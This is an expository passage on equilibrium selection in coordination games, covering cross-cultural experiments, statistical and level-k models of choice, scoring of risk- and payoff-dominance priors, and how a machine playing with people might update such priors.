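Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Two players each chose one of three ways to divide money. One gave both players 30 cents, and the other two gave one player 50 cents and the other 20. If the players chose different divisions, both got nothing.

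Payoff dominance selects none of the three equilibria, because no division is best for both players. A player who deviates alone from any of them loses their whole payoff, so the product of the deviation losses is 30 × 30 = 900 for the equal division and 20 × 50 = 1,000 for each unequal one. Risk dominance therefore ranks both unequal divisions above the equal one. Reducing the larger share by only 6 cents, from 50 to 44, would lower the product for the unequal divisions to 880 and make the equal division risk-dominant.

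Most people chose the equal division, even though it paid the pair 60 cents in total instead of 70. But people in India chose unequal divisions significantly more often than Americans did. They also responded more strongly than Americans when the researchers prompted players to choose an unequal division.

The Indian participants could have chosen unequal divisions without liking inequality. In *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), an announcement of the findings, Jackson explains that a player who expects the partner to go for an unequal division may be willing to settle for 20 cents. This has a higher expected payoff than choosing the equal division if the partner is more than 1.5 times as likely to hold out for 50 cents as to choose the equal division. So even someone who would prefer 30 cents each might accept 20.

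People predicted their partners' choices more accurately when the partner came from their own population. They also coordinated significantly more often with such partners and earned more. Each group in effect used its own habits as a prior for the other. Indian players wrongly expected Americans to choose unequal divisions, while Americans expected Indians to play as Americans did.

Some of the advantage of meeting someone from the same population would arise even if nobody tried to predict their partner's choice. Suppose 90 per cent of one population and 60 per cent of another choose the first of two options. Random pairs match 82 per cent of the time within the first population and 52 per cent within the second, an average of 67 per cent. Pairs with one person from each population match 58 per cent of the time. The gap between 67 and 58 per cent equals the square of the difference between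 the two populations' shares, so it grows quickly as the populations diverge.

Mixing populations doesn't always make coordination harder. Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, ran an online stag hunt with Chinese and American participants. Americans, especially women, chose stag more often with a Chinese partner, while Chinese men chose it less often with an American partner. The payoffs were the same in every pairing, so the players seem to have used their partner's nationality as a clue, and the two groups drew different conclusions from it.

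### High and low castes in Uttar Pradesh

Countries differ in many ways at once, including language, income and laws, which complicates comparisons between them. Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018), in *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate*, reduced this problem by comparing people from the same villages. In 2006 they recruited 122 men from ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. About half belonged to high castes. The others were Dalits, members of low castes that other Hindus once treated as untouchable. The two groups speak the same language but live in separate hamlets within the villages. The researchers chose households at regular intervals across each village, and a man from each one volunteered.

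In each round, a player received six tokens worth a rupee each and put either six or two of them into a joint project. If both players put in six, each gained 4 tokens. If only one did, he lost 3. A player who put in two always gained 1. This is a stag hunt, with six as stag and two as hare. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner chooses stag with a probability above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A player who deviates alone loses 3 tokens at the stag equilibrium and 4 at the hare equilibrium. Hare is risk-dominant because the product of the two players' deviation losses is 16 at the hare equilibrium and 9 at the stag equilibrium.

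Each man played five rounds with a partner from his own caste group and five with a partner from the other, in random order. He knew whether each partner was high-caste or low-caste, but not who the partner was. He could see a full record of their earlier rounds together.

In the first round, 68 per cent of low-caste men and 53 per cent of high-caste men chose stag. The threshold lies between these shares. Stag would have gained an average of 1.76 tokens against a random low-caste player and 0.71 against a random high-caste player, compared with 1 from hare. A moderate difference in first-round choices can therefore change which choice is better.

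The gap between the groups then widened. During the first five rounds, the share of low-caste pairs in which both men chose stag rose from 27 to 67 per cent. High-caste pairs showed no such trend. In the last round of a pairing, both men chose stag in 73 per cent of low-caste pairs, 50 per cent of mixed pairs and 32 per cent of high-caste pairs. The researchers' Brookings summary, *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*, reports that by round ten a third of high-caste pairs appear to have developed a convention of both choosing hare.

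Payoff dominance therefore predicted the choices of low-caste pairs well once they had some experience, as it had for fixed pairs of American students in earlier experiments. Neither criterion predicted the choices of high-caste pairs well, since some settled on stag, some on hare, and others were still choosing differently at the end.

High-caste and low-caste men differed most after a man had chosen stag and his partner had chosen hare. In the next round, 71 per cent of low-caste men chose stag again, but only 42 per cent of high-caste men did. Among men whose partner came from their own caste group, the shares were 68 and 32 per cent. When both players had chosen stag, roughly 90 per cent chose it again, whatever their castes. High-caste men could maintain a stag convention but had trouble recovering from a failed attempt to start one.

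Brooks and colleagues attribute this to a culture of honour, in which a man protects his reputation by responding aggressively to slights. A high-caste player who lost 3 tokens may have taken the loss as an insult, while a low-caste player may have seen it as a misunderstanding. A player can punish a partner in this game only by choosing hare, which also makes it harder for the pair to reach the stag equilibrium.

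To test this explanation, the researchers surveyed 241 men in the same area. They described situations in which one man harmed another and the victim beat the offender in return. When the harm was a robbery by a known thief, high-caste and low-caste men were about equally likely to think the beating justified. When the harm was more ambiguous, 37 per cent of high-caste men and 17 per cent of low-caste men said they would do something aggressive themselves. For a marriage between castes, the figures were 78 and 35 per cent.

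The study also found evidence against several other explanations. High-caste men were richer and better educated on average, but after the researchers controlled for land, housing and schooling, a high-caste man with a high-caste partner was still 40 percentage points less likely to choose stag after a loss than a man in a low-caste pair. The gap was larger among men who lived in mud huts than among those in better houses, so retaliation does not seem to have depended on being rich enough to bear the losses. In a separate experiment, high-caste men were at least as willing as low-caste men to trust a stranger with money.

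The researchers acknowledge that this evidence does not prove that honour caused the difference. A man may choose hare after a loss because he wants revenge or because he expects his partner to choose hare again. If he thinks his partner is 80 per cent likely to switch to stag, stag is worth 2.6 tokens on average, and he will choose hare only if revenge is worth more than 1.6 tokens to him. If he thinks his partner is only 50 per cent likely to switch, he should choose hare even if he has no interest in revenge. Choices alone do not show which explanation is right, and the survey on retaliation supports only the revenge explanation, and only indirectly.

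High-caste men's response to a loss also depended on their partner's caste. After a loss to a low-caste partner, they were only 17 percentage points less likely to choose stag than men in low-caste pairs, and this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that high-caste men expect better behaviour from one another and so take a loss to another high-caste man more personally. The experiment was small, with only about thirty high-caste pairs and thirty low-caste pairs.

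### Groups with similar averages

Two other studies found almost no difference between countries on average, but clear differences in more specific comparisons. In Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), *Collectivism-individualism*, 93 students at a university in Israel and 95 at a university in China each saw a series of boards showing circles and squares. They assigned every circle to a square, and scored a point if an unseen partner from the same university made exactly the same assignments. They saw no results until the end. Every successful match earned the same score, so neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance could favour one match over another.

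Players mostly assigned each circle to the nearest square, kept neighbouring circles together, or tried to give each side the same number of circles. On the ten boards that everyone saw, an Israeli student would have matched a random Israeli partner 52.07 per cent of the time on average. For the Chinese students, the figure was 52.04 per cent.

The two groups differed more on individual boards. The Chinese students matched more often on seven of the ten, though one of these differences was not significant. On one board with a circle halfway between two squares, the rates were 48 per cent for the Chinese students and 34 per cent for the Israelis. But on a completely symmetrical board, the Israelis matched 74 per cent of the time and the Chinese 49 per cent. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to treat the item on the right as focal. This could be because Hebrew is read from right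 to left, a habit that has little to do with whether a society is individualist or collectivist.

Differences among students at the same university were much larger than the average difference between the universities. When the researchers grouped students by the rules they used, one group of Israelis matched others only 23 per cent of the time and another 62 per cent. The corresponding groups of Chinese students matched 24 and 58 per cent of the time. About 23 per cent of the Israelis fell into two groups that used rules inconsistently, and the Chinese sample had no equivalent groups. An observer would therefore learn far more from a student's rule than from the student's country.

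In *Gender Effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2021) studied about 1,700 people in India and Norway. Each person played once with someone from the same country. If they coordinated, one got 1,000 points and the other 500. Otherwise, both got nothing. As in the restaurant version of this game, neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance selects an equilibrium.

In both countries, about half the people tried for the equilibrium that would give them 1,000 points, but about 70 per cent expected their partner to try for it. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that Indians and Norwegians play the game the same way.

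Some people changed their behaviour when they learned their partner's gender. Indian women without a university degree were about 20 percentage points more likely to try for the larger payoff with a female partner than with a male one. University-educated Indians showed no such difference. In Norway, the only clear effect was among university-educated men, who tried for the larger payoff more often when paired with other men. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for what each person expected the partner to do. They may therefore reflect how people felt about a man or a woman getting more than they did, though the measure of expectations was crude.

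### Higher efforts in Copenhagen

The Danish evidence comes from the minimum-effort game, in which large American groups had quickly fallen to the safest choice. Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, found that groups of six in Copenhagen often coordinated on the best equilibrium, unlike groups in earlier studies. Raising the group's lowest effort was worth twice what the extra effort cost each person, as in the American game. If a player's five partners decide independently, each partner must be about 87 per cent likely to choose the highest effort before choosing it pays the player more on average than choosing the lowest.

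Risk dominance would predict low effort in groups of six, and payoff dominance would predict the high effort that many of these groups reached. The payoffs don't explain why students in Copenhagen were so confident in one another. They may all have expected people in general to cooperate, but the sample came from a single city, and people elsewhere in the country might behave differently.

### Other explanations for the differences

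Researchers often attribute differences like these to culture, which can mean beliefs about other people, preferences, or habits of attention. Before deciding which of these explains a difference, an observer should check whether the samples differ in some simpler way.

Sampling is the most obvious concern. In the study by Adriani and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the Indian participants had a university education, compared with 12 per cent of the Indian population. About 69 per cent lived in a big city, although only 35 per cent of Indians live in urban areas of any size. The Norwegian participants were much closer to the Norwegian population. The study therefore partly compares an educated, urban minority of Indians with a fairly typical cross-section of Norwegians. The Indian workers whom Jackson and Xing recruited online also differ from the villagers in Uttar Pradesh in ways that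 could affect how they play.

Education may itself affect choices, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other factors that accompany it. Adriani and colleagues found gender effects only among less educated Indians and only among highly educated Norwegians, so more schooling did not change behaviour in the same direction in both countries. Differences in stated views about gender roles did not explain the pattern. In Uttar Pradesh, finishing high school made no significant difference to whether a man chose stag.

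Language can affect how people play a game even when the payoffs stay the same. A translation may make one option sound more cooperative or more natural, and the direction of writing may affect which side of a screen people look at first. Adriani and colleagues offered their instructions in Hindi, English and Norwegian, and recruited their Indian participants mainly from Hindi-speaking states. The Uttar Pradesh study avoids this problem because the same team explained the game to both castes in a language they shared.

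The stakes also varied widely. The men in Uttar Pradesh earned an average of 77 rupees, about one and a half times the daily wage for unskilled work, in a session lasting about four hours. Jackson and Xing's players could win at most 50 cents per game, and the Israeli and Chinese students played for points towards a course grade. Even the same payment can be worth more in one country than in another, as fifty cents buys more in India than in the United States. Scaling all the payoffs equally doesn't change which equilibrium either criterion selects, but it might change how people play.

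A result may also fail to hold in the same country at a different time or with a different sample. Holm found in 2000 that Swedish and American students were more aggressive towards women than towards men in the battle of the sexes game. A 2014 study of a large sample of Swedes did not replicate the effect. Attitudes in Sweden may have changed, or the students may not have been typical of the country.

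### Nationality and convention

Nationality is sometimes an excellent guide to which convention a person follows. A driver in Norway almost certainly keeps right, because the same law applies throughout the country and drivers constantly meet one another. Few other conventions follow national borders so closely, because most citizens of a large country never meet. The same person may also follow different conventions with relatives, colleagues and strangers.

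The Indian results show that nationality alone says little about how people will choose. People in India chose unequal outcomes more often than Americans did in one game, but in another they tried for the larger payoff about as often as Norwegians did. In the stag hunt, low-caste pairs behaved more like earlier pairs of American students than like high-caste pairs from the same villages. An observer who used a single prior for all Indians would have missed this difference between castes, which was the most important one in that experiment.

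Narrower categories have similar problems. In the first round in Uttar Pradesh, the best guess is that a man of either caste will choose stag, so learning his caste doesn't change the guess. Caste is more useful after a man has lost tokens by choosing stag alone, when the best guess is stag for a low-caste man and hare for a high-caste man. If the two groups are equally common, knowing a man's caste then raises the share of correct guesses from 56 or 57 per cent to about 64 per cent.

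The outcome of a pair's previous round can be more informative than either man's caste. After both players had chosen stag, an observer could have predicted that a man would choose it again and been right about 90 per cent of the time without knowing his background. A group label is most useful before the observer has seen someone play, and even then it is only one reason to shift the starting probabilities. In the first round, the odds that a man would choose stag were 2.1 to 1 if he was low-caste and 1.1 to 1 if he was high-caste.

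## Statistical models fitted to people's choices

An observer can fit a statistical model to people's past choices and use it to predict later ones. These models usually include unmeasured quantities, such as how much people enjoy succeeding together or how much they trust each other. Different combinations of values for these quantities can fit the past choices equally well but predict different choices when conditions change.

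### Three explanations for the same choices

Suppose 70 per cent of people hunt stag when x = 6. The other 30 per cent hunt hare because they care only about the meat and think their partner is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag. The stag hunters may expect the same even odds but value a shared stag at 15 instead of 10 because they enjoy succeeding together. They may instead care only about the meat but think their partner is 75 per cent likely to hunt stag. Or they may expect even odds but be willing to give up 2.5 units of meat to avoid breaking a norm against hunting hare.

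Under all three explanations, the 70 per cent hunt stag until a hare is worth 7.5, so changing x won't distinguish between the explanations if beliefs stay the same. Other changes will, and the table shows the value of x at which the 70 per cent would switch to hare after each one.

| Explanation | No change | Shared stag pays 12 | Partner known to be 25% likely to hunt stag | Choices hidden from others |
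|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value joint success | 7.5 | 8.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| They expect the partner to join | 7.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| They follow a norm | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 5 |

If an experimenter pays 12 for a shared stag and sets x, the value of a hare, at 8.8, the 70 per cent will keep hunting stag only if they are confident in their partner. If x is 4.5 and they meet someone from a group that hunts stag a quarter of the time, they will hunt stag only if they follow the norm. When x is above 10, even someone certain that the partner will join does better with hare, so anyone who still hunts stag must be motivated by something other than their own payoff.

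Asking people what they expect is more direct. Confident people would put the partner's chance of joining at 75 per cent, and the others would say 50. But people may adjust their answers to justify their choices, even if the experimenter pays for accuracy.

Real changes are rarely as clean as those in the table. Raising x makes hare more attractive, but it may also make people less confident in their partners. Pairing people with someone from another group may change what they want as well as what they expect, as may have happened with the high-caste men in Uttar Pradesh. Hiding choices removes other people's disapproval, but someone who breaks a norm in private may still feel guilty.

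### Estimating payoffs from field data

Economists who study firms can rarely run such tests. They see which firms entered a market and have to infer the profits from those decisions. If the game has several equilibria, the profits alone don't determine the probability of each outcome, so they can't simply look for the profits that make the observed decisions most likely.

One solution is to leave the selection rule open. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, showed that a model can still bound how often each outcome occurs. Suppose 10 per cent of hunters always prefer stag, 10 per cent always prefer hare, and 80 per cent want to match their partner. Partners know each other's tastes and play an equilibrium without randomising. If tastes are independent, 64 per cent of pairs contain two flexible hunters and so have two equilibria. The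 other 36 per cent have only one equilibrium, and they consist of 17 per cent who both hunt stag, 17 per cent who both hunt hare, and 2 per cent who choose differently. The share of all pairs hunting stag together must therefore lie between 17 per cent, if none of the pairs with two equilibria do so, and 81 per cent, if all of them do.

An economist who observes a share of 85 per cent can reject these assumptions about tastes, but one who observes 50 per cent can't. Assuming payoff dominance would narrow the range to a single value, 81 per cent. If the true share is 50 per cent because many flexible pairs have settled on hare, an economist who made that assumption would wrongly conclude that more hunters dislike stag than really do.

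Tamer also showed that the data can sometimes determine the payoffs exactly without a selection rule. This requires an observable factor that strongly affects one player's payoffs but doesn't directly affect the other's. For example, if there are no hares on Ben's land, he will hunt stag whatever Ann does. Ann's choice then depends only on her own payoffs, and the game has only one equilibrium.

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, estimated the equilibrium selection rule along with the payoffs. Their method computes every equilibrium of a game and uses a logit formula to give each one a probability based on its features. These probabilities form a prior over equilibria, with the weight on each feature estimated from observed behaviour instead of set by an axiom.

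The economists applied the method to contractors deciding whether to bid for highway projects in California. An equilibrium was more likely to occur if it maximised the contractors' joint profits and if no other equilibrium was better for all of them. It was also more likely if it had a higher Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains together, or if it involved randomising. The first two findings suggest giving efficient equilibria more weight, but not all the weight. But bidding differs from a stag hunt because a contractor usually gains when rivals stay out. The estimates also depend on a correct model of profits, since the economists inferred both profits and equilibrium selection from the same decisions.

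### Differences between individuals

Silva, an economist at the University of East Anglia, proposed a criterion that trades the payoff of stag against the risk and allows for preferences the observer can't see. In the basic stag hunt, let α be x/10. The criterion, called relative salience, is the ratio

σ = [e / (e + e^α)] ÷ [e^α / (e^α + e^(1−α))].

The first bracket is the probability that a randomly chosen person would favour stag when comparing the two equilibria's payoffs. The second is the probability that they would favour hare when comparing the deviation losses. Both probabilities come from assuming that each person's private tastes add random noise to the comparison. The criterion predicts stag if σ is above 1.

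At x = 6 the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, so σ is 1.09 and the prediction is stag. The prediction switches to hare at x = 6.67, which is between the switch points for risk dominance (x = 5) and payoff dominance (x = 10). At x = 6.67, the extra payoff from sharing a stag equals the difference between the two deviation losses.

In the ten pooled experiments described earlier, σ helped to explain last-round choices even after Silva controlled for the threshold and the other measures of risk. A 0.01 increase in σ was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in a person's chance of hunting stag in the first round and 0.8 in the last. On average, a majority of people kept hunting stag only when σ was above about 1.15, which corresponds to x below about 5.6 in the basic game. Experienced groups' choices were therefore closer to risk dominance than the criterion's own cutoff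 suggests.

These results measure how well the formula fits data that Silva already had, so they don't show how well it predicts new games. The formula also doesn't measure anyone's preferences. It assumes that private tastes vary by the same amount in every population, so it can't identify a village whose members enjoy hunting hare alone. Silva found that a version without the random tastes fitted less well, which supports including them in the formula but doesn't show what people liked.

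People also differ in what they know about each other's knowledge. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) models this using data from an experiment by Thomas and colleagues (2014), in which a butcher and a baker could each earn 1 by working alone. If they made hot dogs together, each earned 1.10 when the price was high but only 0.40 when it was low. Someone who tried to make hot dogs alone earned nothing.

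All the participants learned that the price was high, but they had different information about what their partner knew. Some had no information about this. Others learned that the partner knew the price but didn't know that the participant knew it too. In a third version, the partner knew that the participant knew the price, but didn't know that the participant was aware of this. In the last version, a loudspeaker announced the price to both of them.

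Krafft and colleagues proposed that people try to cooperate with a probability equal to their confidence that the price is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Their confidence that all these conditions hold can be no higher than their confidence in the least certain one. The model therefore predicted the same rate of cooperation in the second and third versions, and the observed rates were similar. It fitted better than three alternatives, including one based on a limited number of reasoning steps. But the researchers had only four rates to fit and no separate data for testing the model. They also chose the prior probability of a high price partly because it improved the fit.

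Thomas and colleagues found that choices in their two-person experiments didn't respond to payoff changes. If so, a payoff-based criterion can't explain why cooperation varied there. The loudspeaker version is closest to the games the criteria were designed for, because both people knew the payoffs. Its threshold was 0.91, so risk dominance predicts that everyone would work alone, but many tried to cooperate. People in other experiments clearly responded to payoffs, so the lack of response that Thomas and colleagues found may apply only to certain situations.

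### Levels of reasoning

Researchers often predict first choices in an unfamiliar game by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players to level-1 players, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), players choose the best reply to a mixture of all lower levels.

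In a symmetric stag hunt, both models amount to risk dominance plus random play. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose stag or hare with equal probability, and hunts hare if x is above 5. Players at level 2 and above then expect the partner to hunt hare and do the same. Camerer and colleagues suggested an average level of 1.5, which makes 22 per cent of people level-0. The model predicts that 11 per cent of people will hunt stag whether x is 5.1 or 9.9.

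The models' predictions differ from those of risk dominance in the battle of the sexes. If both players are at level 1, Ann goes to Luigi's and Ben to Fabio's, and if both are at level 2, they swap restaurants and still don't meet. They meet only if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2, or if a level-0 player happens to choose the same restaurant as the other player.

*Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) recommends adding mistakes that players make less often as the payoff they lose by them grows. Its preferred version has an average level of 1.12. At x = 6, this version predicts that 46 per cent of people will hunt stag if a shared stag pays 10 cents, and 21 per cent if it pays a dollar. If level-0 players choose at random, no model of this kind can predict a share above half when x is above 5. Yet 61 per cent of people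 hunted stag in the first round of Silva's ten experiments, where hare was nearly always risk-dominant.

One remedy is to change what level-0 players do. In a 2014 paper, the same two researchers improved the predictions significantly by having these players favour options with certain features, such as being part of the outcome with the largest total payoff.

The share of level-0 players can be hard to identify. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-k model, the plausible values ranged from 1 to 42 per cent, because a level-0 player choosing at random looks the same in the data as a more sophisticated player making a mistake. A model with costly mistakes gave a much narrower range, 29 to 35 per cent. For the original cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated an average level only about half the recommended 1.5.

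### How scores treat a confident mistake

Researchers score predictions in several ways, and which prior scores best can depend on the method. The simplest method is to check whether the predicted choice was the most common one. If 70 per cent of people hunt stag at x = 6, a prior that predicts stag with certainty gets a perfect score.

Squared error instead squares the difference between the predicted and actual shares. If 70% of people choose stag, predicting stag with certainty gives an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, while predicting even odds gives (0.5 − 0.7)², or 0.04. A logarithmic score is the average, across people, of the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to each person's actual choice. Scores closer to zero are better.

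| Forecast at x = 6 | Probability of stag | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, by payoff dominance | 1 | 0.09 | −∞ |
| Certainty, by risk dominance | 0 | 0.49 | −∞ |
| Near-certainty of stag | 0.99 | 0.08 | −1.39 |
| Payoff dominance with 20% random play | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.76 |
| Risk dominance with 20% random play | 0.10 | 0.36 | −1.64 |
| In proportion to the loss products | 0.31 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
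| By basin of attraction | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.79 |
| Even odds | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| The actual share | 0.70 | 0 | −0.61 |

If a prior assigns probability 1 to stag, a single hare hunter makes its logarithmic score infinitely bad, however many others hunt stag. Data also cannot update such a prior. Allowing for 20 per cent random play makes the score finite. Payoff dominance still scores worse than even odds here, although most people chose the option it favours.

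### Predicting choices in new games

Four studies test predictions of first choices across large sets of games. Most of the games are not stag hunts, and none of the studies reports how many are coordination games.

| Study | Games | What is known about the number of coordination games | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Leyton-Brown | 142 | 70 games have several equilibria, but not all are coordination games | Logarithmic |
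| Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* | 486 | No count | Most common choice |
| Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* | 1,208 payoff tables | About 396, including games where players want to choose differently | Squared error |
| *General Social Agents* | 1,500 | 1,020 games have several symmetric equilibria, but not all are coordination games | Logarithmic |

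Zhu and colleagues generated 22 versions of each type of game in which neither player has a dominant option. Eighteen of these types have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which gives the figure of 396.

Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to some of their games and tested it on the rest. The most accurate of the established models assumed that people reason to different depths and make a mistake less often the more payoff it would lose them. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly, even with some random play added. In 82 per cent of the games, at least one person made a choice that had zero probability in every equilibrium.

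To avoid assuming a selection rule, the researchers scored Nash equilibrium twice, once using the best-fitting equilibrium in each game and once using the worst-fitting one. In the 70 games with several equilibria, the range between these two scores included the scores of at least two of the three simpler behavioural models, so selection matters a great deal in such games. But an observer couldn't have used the best-fitting equilibrium to make a forecast, because finding it required knowing what people had chosen.

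Fudenberg and Liang tested payoff dominance more directly. They tried to predict the most common choice in games with three options per player, comparing payoff dominance mainly with a level-1 rule that allowed for risk aversion. This rule worked well in ordinary games, so they used an algorithm to generate 200 games in which it was likely to fail. The table shows one player's payoffs in a typical example, which is symmetric.

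| Own choice | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 70 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same option, whichever of the three it is. Payoff dominance selects option 1. A level-1 player chooses option 2, which has the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. Option 2 also risk-dominates each of the other two.

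In the 200 generated games, payoff dominance correctly predicted the most common choice 65 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the level-1 rule and 33 per cent for guessing. This comparison favours payoff dominance because the researchers had picked games that were hard to predict with the level-1 rule. Across all 486 games, payoff dominance was right 56 per cent of the time and the level-1 rule 68 per cent. The test also treated a game's only equilibrium as payoff-dominant, so some of the correct predictions did not require selecting between equilibria.

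The two rules tended to fail in different games. Only payoff dominance was right in 115 games, only the level-1 rule was right in 175, and neither was right in 41. Using payoff dominance when it made a prediction and the level-1 rule otherwise raised accuracy to 72 per cent. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict which rule would work in each game, and it did better than either rule alone.

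Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in two-by-two games. Nash equilibrium predicted these choices with a squared error of 0.16, nearly twice that of random guessing. A model with level-1 reasoning, noise and risk aversion closed 82 per cent of the gap between random guessing and a neural network trained on the choices. Letting the levels and the noise vary from game to game raised this to 97 per cent.

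Payoff dominance also helped predict choices in this study. The most important feature in a simple decision tree was whether some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs, as hunting stag together does in the stag hunt. People's choices were also less noisy in such games, according to the researchers' model. Adding the number of equilibria to the model's other features didn't improve its estimates of noise. Coordination games may therefore be fairly easy for people when one equilibrium is obviously best for everyone.

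*General Social Agents* comes closest to scoring Harsanyi and Selten's theory as a prior. The researchers defined 883,320 games in which two players each choose a number, earn points based on it, and may earn a bonus that depends on both numbers. They drew 1,500 of these at random, and about three people played each one.

Some of the games are effectively stag hunts. Suppose two players each choose a number from 5 to 14, earn that many points, and get a bonus of 15 if both choose 5. Choosing 14 guarantees 14 points. Choosing 5 earns 20 points if the partner also chooses 5 and 5 points otherwise, so it is better only if the partner is more than 60 per cent likely to choose 5, the same threshold as in the stag hunt at x = 6.

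The researchers made predictions with copies of the language model GPT-4o, each instructed to reason to a certain depth, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched people's choices in one earlier game. On average, these agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the Harsanyi–Selten procedure did, even with 20 per cent random play added to the procedure. They gave those choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely. The procedure therefore gave people's choices about 12 per cent less probability than the uniform guess did. The cognitive hierarchy model, with an average level of 1.5, did even worse than the procedure.

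This result is a reason not to use the procedure as a confident prior for people's first choices. It doesn't show how well either criterion predicts those choices, because many of the games have no coordination problem and the procedure often selected an equilibrium in which players randomise. The agents outperformed the procedure by a similar margin whether both players could earn the bonus or only one could.

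### Scoring the two criteria as priors

None of these studies scores payoff dominance and risk dominance separately as priors over choices. *General Social Agents* scores them as parts of a single procedure and doesn't report separate scores for the games that each criterion decided. Its count of risk-dominant selections (1,026) is also larger than the number of games that needed a selection (1,020). Fudenberg and Liang test payoff dominance without using it to assign probabilities to choices, and they don't test risk dominance.

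The experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues with sixteen stag hunts allows a small direct comparison of the priors. The next table applies the logarithmic score to the ten games whose results appeared earlier. For readability, it shows each score as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the prior gave to what people chose.

| Prior | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance with 20% random play | 0.39 | 0.33 |
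| Risk dominance with 20% random play | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| In proportion to the loss products | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| By basin of attraction | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Even odds | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No prior based on payoffs beat even odds in the first round, but risk dominance and both graded priors did by the last round. The average errors reported earlier followed the same pattern.

A prior's score depends heavily on how confident the prior is. A prior that gave the risk-dominant choice a 75 per cent chance in every game, instead of 90, would have scored 0.57 in the last round, better than any prior in the table. But the 75 per cent figure comes from the same results it is used to predict, so an observer would need to test it on other games before relying on it.

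## Reasons for a machine not to impose a criterion on people

A machine that hunts with villagers affects what they earn, and perhaps what they do next, while an observer who misjudges them only gets a bad score. The machine can use risk dominance or payoff dominance as a prior, initially treating one equilibrium as more likely and revising that view as people act. Or it can impose the criterion, acting as if people will follow the selected equilibrium even when they keep doing something else.

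Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that equilibrium selection comes up more directly when building learning agents than when describing people. A theorist can predict that people will play some equilibrium without saying which one, but a machine has to choose an action.

### How quickly a prior can change

Suppose x is 6 and nine villagers in ten hunt stag. A machine starts with a strong prior based on risk dominance, giving 95 per cent to a hare convention and 5 per cent to a stag convention. It assumes that nine in ten villagers follow whichever convention the village has. The table shows how these probabilities change if the first villagers it observes all hunt stag.

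| Stag hunters seen | Probability of a stag convention | Chance that the next partner hunts stag | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | Hare |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | Hare |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | Stag |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | Stag |

Each stag hunter the machine meets multiplies the odds of a stag convention by nine, and each hare hunter divides them by nine. The machine should therefore join the stag hunt once it has met two more stag hunters than hare hunters. This takes two and a half meetings on average in this village, so the strong prior does little harm here even though it is wrong. In a village where nine in ten hunt hare, the prior is right, and the chance that the machine ever abandons it is only 1 in 81.

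A machine that is certain of a hare convention hunts hare for ever. It gets 6 from each hunt instead of an average of 9, and every villager who hunts stag with it gets nothing instead of 10. A very strong prior differs from certainty because evidence can overturn it. A machine that gave the stag convention one chance in a million would still reverse its prediction once stag hunters outnumbered hare hunters by seven.

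The losses are different when a machine imposes stag on a village of hare hunters. The machine would average only 1 per hunt, but its hare-hunting partners would still get their 6. A machine can also forecast people's choices well and still impose an equilibrium, if it never changes what it does in response to what it learns about them.

### Errors about payoffs

A machine usually has to estimate the payoffs, and both criteria can fail if its estimates are wrong. Suppose a hare is worth 4 units of meat, so both criteria select stag, but the villagers also value hunting alone, at the equivalent of 7 more units. They would prefer a hare to a share of a stag, so a machine that insisted on hunting stag would have no partners.

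Errors about payoffs are a weak objection to using a criterion as a prior, because a few observations would correct the forecast. Those observations would not correct the machine's estimate of what people want, since villagers who doubt one another and villagers who like hunting alone make the same choices. Such errors are therefore a better reason not to change people's behaviour for their own good than not to predict it.

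### The cost of failed coordination

In the corridor, a machine that always keeps right will collide with 90 per cent of the people in a town where nine in ten keep left. If it starts by treating left and right as equally likely and copies the first person it sees, it will collide with the next person 18 per cent of the time. Knowing the local convention for certain would reduce this only to 10 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from a single observation.

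*A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar benefit in a simulation in which a robot and a person shared a workspace. The person could be defensive, selfish or inclined to follow norms. A robot that inferred the equilibrium as it worked had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner.

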